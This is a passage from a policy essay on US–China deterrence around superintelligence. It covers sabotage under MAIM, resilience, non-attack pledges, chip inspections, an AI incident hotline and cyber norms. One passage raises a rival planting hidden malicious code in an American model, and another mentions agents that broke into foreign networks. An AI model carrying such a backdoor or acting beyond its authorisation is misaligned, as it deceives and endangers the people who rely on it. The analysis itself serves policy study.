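Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The United States could build slightly larger data centres and hand slightly more research to AI each month. Chinese leaders might never see a point at which the danger clearly justified a confrontation.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks that would be much too late. A company could legitimately use AI to write software one month and direct the same AI towards improving itself the next. A government also cannot easily forbid only the dangerous abilities, because a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at AI research too. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to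 its abilities after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a similarly vague threat and clarify it through regular talks. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility of a shootdown still discourages it.

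These replies show that a line can be vague and still deter. However, both sides can see a failed power grid or a jet over a border. The share of a company's research that AI does without human help is mostly hidden, and engineers inside the company might disagree about it. A government would be uncertain about where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

Abecassis's objection about timing is harder to answer, because nobody has observed a full recursion and the forecasts could be wrong. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place for frontier AI. Outsiders can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that transparency measures could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so they and Abecassis partly disagree about how much to give up. A limit on chips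 would also delay useful AI, and the governments that would have to accept it currently want their companies to build more.

### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage usually delays an AI project without ending it, because developers can restart from saved copies and rebuild damaged sites. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept working at a slower pace. He had not yet seen unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample was small.

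Deterrence is much weaker if a sabotaged project can recover. Suppose a government loses 5 when a rival sabotages its project but still has an even chance of winning the prize of 10 later. On average it ends up with 0, the same as if it had never raced. It would then race unless it was certain that its rival would stop it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a related problem. A country that stops its own programme for fear of sabotage loses the programme, which is roughly what it would have lost to sabotage. In the model, *L* is then close to 0, because an attack leaves the country no worse off than giving up would have, and the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) rises almost to 1. This overstates the problem if an attack also destroys equipment or leads to a war, but a country that expected to lose its AI programme anyway may consider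 the loss of equipment minor.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend money on protecting itself, which would leave less for research. If the threats were tied to the riskiest methods, the rival might also choose safer ones. And if it kept racing after several warnings, other countries would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

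The reply is a reasonable defence of a more modest goal. Slowing a dangerous project could give diplomats or safety researchers time, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But the reply does not show that sabotage can reliably stop a determined rival, and the "next steps" could mean war, which MAIM is meant to help prevent.

Sabotage might also do harm beyond the time lost to repairs. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to trust the model with military work, which would make a decisive advantage harder to achieve. Making the claim would take China little effort, though the Americans would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

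### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney think the country that threatened sabotage might itself back down. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now. If American officials expected this, they could ignore the threat.

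They could also ignore it because they did not think China was serious. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences. MAIM would also require leaders to start treating AI training, now an ordinary business activity, as a grave provocation.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments will become more willing to disrupt superintelligence projects once they understand the danger, and that MAD, too, would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. States would not have to change much to prepare, since spies already watch rivals' AI and military hackers look for ways to disrupt data centres. A state could prove that it was serious by starting with mild attacks and gradually escalating.

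They also reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. This argument is a weak legal defence under the UN Charter, because training a model is not an armed attack, but a government might still find it persuasive.

The replies are fairly convincing for espionage and covert hacking, which states already carry out without going to war, but weak for missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example counts against them here, because if the vague threat of a nuclear response has helped protect American power stations from cyberattack, a similar threat could protect American data centres. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's post called this "effective hardening" and considered it plausible though destabilising.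 A country might therefore hesitate to use the attacks most likely to do lasting damage.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack. That threat would be more dangerous to carry out than sabotage, and harder to believe.

### A dash or a war

Rehman and colleagues also fear that MAIM would encourage countries to rush, although it is meant to discourage this. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block any later attack, so countries would have a strong reason to finish quickly and in secret.

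Suppose, in a variation on the model, that a rival has a 10% chance each month of detecting and stopping a project. A careful project that takes 12 months has about a 72% chance of being stopped, which is above the 67% threshold, so the threat would deter it. A rushed project that takes four months has only about a 34% chance of being stopped, so it would still be worthwhile, even though the people rushing would have less time to make sure that they could control their AI.

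The rival might also attack too early. Rehman and colleagues expect both sides to study each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how this could become a spiral in which each government suspects that the other is about to attack its AI project, knows that the other suspects the same, and may therefore conclude that it should attack first.

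Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that without an agreed escalation ladder or communication, frightened states would still attack one another and would be more likely to misjudge when to do it. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. MAIM's stated ladders and inspections are meant to make such decisions less desperate.

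Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the incentive to attack, but their case that publicly adopting it would reduce the danger is weaker. Talks and inspections could help, but countries could agree on those without threatening to sabotage each other. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that voluntary limits would not last without a way to detect and stop violations. Even so, the threat of sabotage could lead each side to hide the information inspectors would need.

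Efforts to protect AI systems are another source of instability. A country that feared sabotage might start moving its chips underground. Its rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished. Mazarr wants countries to disperse, conceal and harden their AI systems because he thinks a country that can survive an attack will be calmer. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that hardening would cause panic because rivals could no longer stop one another.

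Much of this dispute depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a long series of advances that come much sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks no single moment would give one country complete power. If he is right, there would be no dangerous leap for MAIM to prevent, and attacking an AI project would be a needless risk. If AI systems that do AI research produced superintelligence within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a country that had only made itself harder to attack might still end up at its rival's mercy. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

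### How likely MAIM is, and whether to want it

Delaney's IAPS paper, written in late 2025 after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied, attempts to estimate whether the descriptive claim will come true. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is deciding whether to interfere. He breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

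- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney suspects that China's leaders may find predictions of world domination hard to believe. He also thinks the case for sabotage is strong, but that governments may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start. He expects most American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though politicians may fear looking weak.

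The result is one researcher's judgement, and small changes to the probabilities affect it considerably. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by 10 would give 15%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that American leaders might foresee an attack, expect to back down, and slow their AI before China did anything. That would be the clearest success for deterrence, but it would not satisfy the second claim, because no attack would take place. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, or at least not to race visibly.

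To assess whether MAIM would be desirable, Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Someone who thinks researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept a serious risk of conflict to gain that time, but anyone who thinks researchers are nearly ready to do so, or that sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war, should reject MAIM. People also disagree about how much worse American domination would be than a future in which both countries kept their power.

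Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead harden its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear thresholds and an agreed escalation ladder. It would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which MAIM would rule out. A Chinese leader who feared that victory would have a strong reason to act before the defences were ready.

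Even if both countries accepted MAIM, they would have to maintain it for years while AI continued to improve. Delaney thinks its survival would depend mainly on verification. Unless each side could check that the other was complying, each would have a reason to start a secret project before the other did.

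## Defence, restraint and communication between rivals

MAIM discourages a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes gentler ways to prevent attacks. A country can make its AI projects hard to disrupt, so that an attacker would gain little. It can also reassure and reward its rival, for example by sharing technology, so that the rival has more to lose by attacking. Rivals can keep talking in a crisis and agree on targets that neither should attack.

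### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, a country can ride out an attack if it can survive and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that sabotage would do little to interrupt American progress, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly.

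The case for resilience draws on the Cold War. In the 1950s, a surprise attack on a few airfields might have destroyed most of a country's nuclear bombers. Both superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that enough would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, suggested in 1962 that the balance would be more stable once the Soviet Union had a secure force too. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a data centre that survives an attack can't be used to retaliate as a missile can. Resilience reduces what an attacker gains, but the armed forces would still have to provide the threat of retaliation.

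Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options as possible for later, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A country that can absorb an attack doesn't need to know exactly how close its rival is to AGI, whereas under MAIM it would.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason to value resilience. He expects AI accidents, misuse and disruption to become a normal part of life, so a country's long-run success depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from these problems. If the winner of the race gained 10 from AI but lost 5 to accidents, a slower country that gained 8 and lost 2 would be better off. This argument fails if the winner can use its lead to dominate everyone else.

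Resilience could be expensive. Frelinger and Mueller claim that Rideout would cost relatively little, but *Analytical Evaluation Report*, an anonymous blog post from April 2026, doubts this because the plan includes spare capacity, protection for staff and new government agencies. The post is a weak source, but the doubt is reasonable. A second cluster the size of Project Rainier would cost at least 5.5% of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year. A developer could recover much of this by renting the second cluster to ordinary customers until the developer needed the chips. But the whole country would benefit from the added stability while one company paid for it, so the government might have to contribute.

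Rideout is weakest against a sudden leap in a rival's AI, because its countermeasures would have to work against abilities nobody had seen before.

### Whether better security would calm a rival

Defences already in place make an attack less tempting. In the earlier worked example, the declining state had a 0.5 chance of winning if it fought at once, and attacked whenever the cost of war, *c*, was below 4. If its rival's defences had already cut that chance to 0.3, it would attack only if *c* was below 2.

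Building defences can be dangerous, though. Suppose the rival's AI is not about to leap ahead, so the odds will still be even next year and the other state has no reason to attack. The rival then announces defences that will cut the other state's chance of winning to 0.3 within a year. That state now does better by attacking first whenever *c* is below 4, even though neither state's AI has changed. If the same defences took four years to build and lowered its chance by 0.05 a year, it would never do better by attacking first.

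Protecting data centres would probably change the odds of a war much less than this, but the example suggests that countries should build in protection from the start instead of rushing to add it during a crisis.

A rival's reaction also depends on the kind of protection. A spare data centre doesn't reduce what a rival knows or put it further behind, but much tighter security around model weights could frighten a rival that had been keeping up by copying. Any added protection would alarm China more if it believed superintelligence would arrive suddenly, because sabotage might then be its last chance to stop the United States.

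China might be calmer if its AI industry could also survive an attack, as McNamara hoped the Soviet nuclear force would be able to. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese industry that it could not easily disrupt. US chip export controls make such resilience harder to build, because a country short of chips can't keep many in reserve.

### Promises not to attack

Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China make formal commitments not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he combines this with three other policies and calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, partly to attribute attacks. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also prepare all of society for AI-related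 harm through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection of essential services.

Mazarr recognises that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He sees the promises as a basis for further steps, such as cooperating to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. That might reassure China more than a promise about data centres would, because China's greatest fear may be what the United States would do after winning the AI race.

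A mutual promise not to attack would also favour the country that is ahead, because the follower would give up a way of stopping the leader's projects. China would probably want something in return, such as a share of the benefits or limits on military use. Even then, each side might doubt the other's word. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials still don't rely on that promise.

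RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to explain why restraint is difficult. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever that rival does. Later versions of the model add repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI.

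Restraint can be worthwhile when rivals face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each country gets 3 a year if neither commits sabotage and 1 if both do, while a country that does it alone gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If they choose only once, each does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does. If they choose every year and the first act of sabotage ends restraint for good, the saboteur gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, compared with continued restraint.

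If a country values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, restraint is then the better choice unless there is more than a 44% chance each year that the competition will end for good, for example because one country gains a decisive advantage. If sabotage takes a year to discover, the saboteur gains 2 in each of two years, and the limit falls to 21%. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain when both sides expect a long competition and can quickly discover cheating. Mazarr expects the transition to superintelligence to be gradual, which would help, but the promises he proposes would be hardest to keep if he is wrong.

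### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI would reduce the motive for attack more directly, because neither country would have to fear a sudden leap by the other. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch": the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt frontier AI development together. Governments would eventually use it for a halt that might last decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under this plan and high under mutual threats of sabotage. They admit that the plan would be difficult to set up and would delay the benefits of AI. They accept such a long delay partly because they believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a belief many governments do not share.

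Chips are the main thing inspectors could count. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the whole training run. Inspectors could then test whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records.

| Evidence | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
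|---|---|---|
| Sales records | How many chips a developer bought | Smuggled chips, or chips from a secret factory |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Sites that nobody declared |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard the chips are working | What they are computing |
| Snapshots and training records | Whether a training run was as large as declared | Training on unmonitored chips |

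Inspecting a random sample of chips could work well at declared sites. If a country had declared 100,000 chips and was secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. Sampling at declared sites would not find chips kept in a secret building, and chip records would not reveal an advance in algorithms.

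Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think it would be more practical to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. Such standards could help protect civilian sites in a war. But a powerful civilian model might still frighten a rival, and a government could secretly use it for military work.

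Rivals could also remove the race by building the most powerful AI together. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a shared programme under multilateral oversight. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but would have kept its bombs until international controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. China could object to a shared AI programme for the same reason if the United States kept its lead during negotiations.

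### Inspections as a source of targets

Inspectors who count chips also learn where they are, and reports on a site's power, cooling and spare capacity would help an attacker decide what to hit. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the Iranian enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but inspectors still do not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is. A government might conclude that secrecy is safer, even though the attacks don't show that inspectors gave away the known plants, which spies and satellites could also find.

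In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Chinese and American officials could each reasonably expect the other country's inspectors to do something similar in an AI data centre.

The objection is weaker for the largest sites, whose locations are already public, than for the reserve sites that a Rideout strategy would depend on, which an enemy could attack first if it knew about them. Inspectors from a neutral body could reduce the danger by reporting totals without locations, though each side would have to trust that body.

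Like MAIM, an agreement to limit AI depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, but the agreement is safer if they can't easily disrupt those projects. A country that accepted inspections would therefore have good reason to protect its sites better, and both sides could agree on the protections in advance so that they didn't look like a bid for dominance.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

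At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive.

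Five days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced an incident channel and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

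It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had begun a dialogue and were establishing the channel, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Before leaving for China, he said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The leaders discussed AI there, but no public report appears to exist of a separate session of the dialogue or of the incident channel coming into use.

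The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety and wanted AI to stay under human control. Bessent claimed a more specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put this in a written statement. Bessent's version would go further than the agreement Biden and Xi reached two years earlier on human control of nuclear weapons, but nobody can check compliance because no terms have been published.

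The talks also leave out much of what could make China fear losing the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The channel might prevent a war over a misunderstood accident, but would do little to prevent one over an expected shift in power.

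### What the Cold War hotline suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced mistakes in translation. Operators tested it every hour.

During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israel mistakenly attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards the ship from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders why the aircraft were flying, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war.

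An AI incident channel could carry the same kind of message about agents that had broken into a foreign network. The channel's value would depend heavily on timing. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance that the attack was deliberate. If an innocent government would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would do so 90% of the time, a denial lowers that chance only to about 47%. A warning that arrives before China has noticed the attack is much stronger evidence of innocence. If an innocent government would send one 60% of the time and a guilty one only 5%, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 8%.

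The American government could send an early warning only if its companies knew what their agents were doing. OpenAI did not know for nine days after the Hugging Face attack began. Companies would have to report unexplained incidents quickly, and governments would have to be willing to pass on incomplete information. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Public accounts of the AI channel do not specify which incidents would count or how quickly a country would have to report them.

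A channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a message that gets through may not change what the other side does. In 2016, the United States used a special link with Moscow to warn Russia against interfering in its election, but the interference continued. Still, such a link costs very little and can help when both governments want to avoid a conflict.

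### Norms for cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or disrupt the services it provides to the public. Under others, states should help victims of attacks and not let attackers use their territory. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. In 2025, governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to continue the work.

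These norms protect AI sites only partly. Each country decides which infrastructure is critical. Britain, for example, added data centres to its list in 2024. A data centre that runs hospital software would fit the norm well, but one that only trains new models would fit less well because it provides no immediate service to the public. The norms also do not forbid espionage, so a state could steal model weights without breaking them.

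The norms are also not binding. The attack on Ukraine's power supply, which the United States blamed on Russia, came in the same month that the General Assembly endorsed them. Norms can still influence behaviour for a while. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. The threat of American sanctions had probably helped to bring about the agreement. Security researchers then saw a fall in Chinese hacking of American companies, but by 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

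### Rules that could protect sites and scientists

No treaty or UN norm appears to give special protection to AI data centres or AI researchers. They have only the general protections of international law. One of the treaties on the laws of war gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because destroying them could cause floods or release radiation, which isn't a risk with data centres.

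A better model might be the agreement that India and Pakistan signed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the sites it covers. The two countries have fought since then, but neither is known to have attacked a listed site. The United States and China could exchange similar lists of AI data centres, starting with large sites whose locations are already public. This would make Mazarr's promise of restraint more specific. But India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and fear radioactive fallout, so the agreement itself may have done little to restrain them.

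A rule protecting scientists would have to avoid listing their names, because an assassin could use the list. A 1973 UN convention protects heads of state, ministers and diplomats abroad by office rather than by name. Governments could similarly promise not to kill, kidnap or threaten civilian AI researchers. They would give up little, since killing one researcher would hardly slow a national AI effort. But a government could break the promise secretly, and governments would struggle to agree on which researchers at companies with military contracts counted as civilians.
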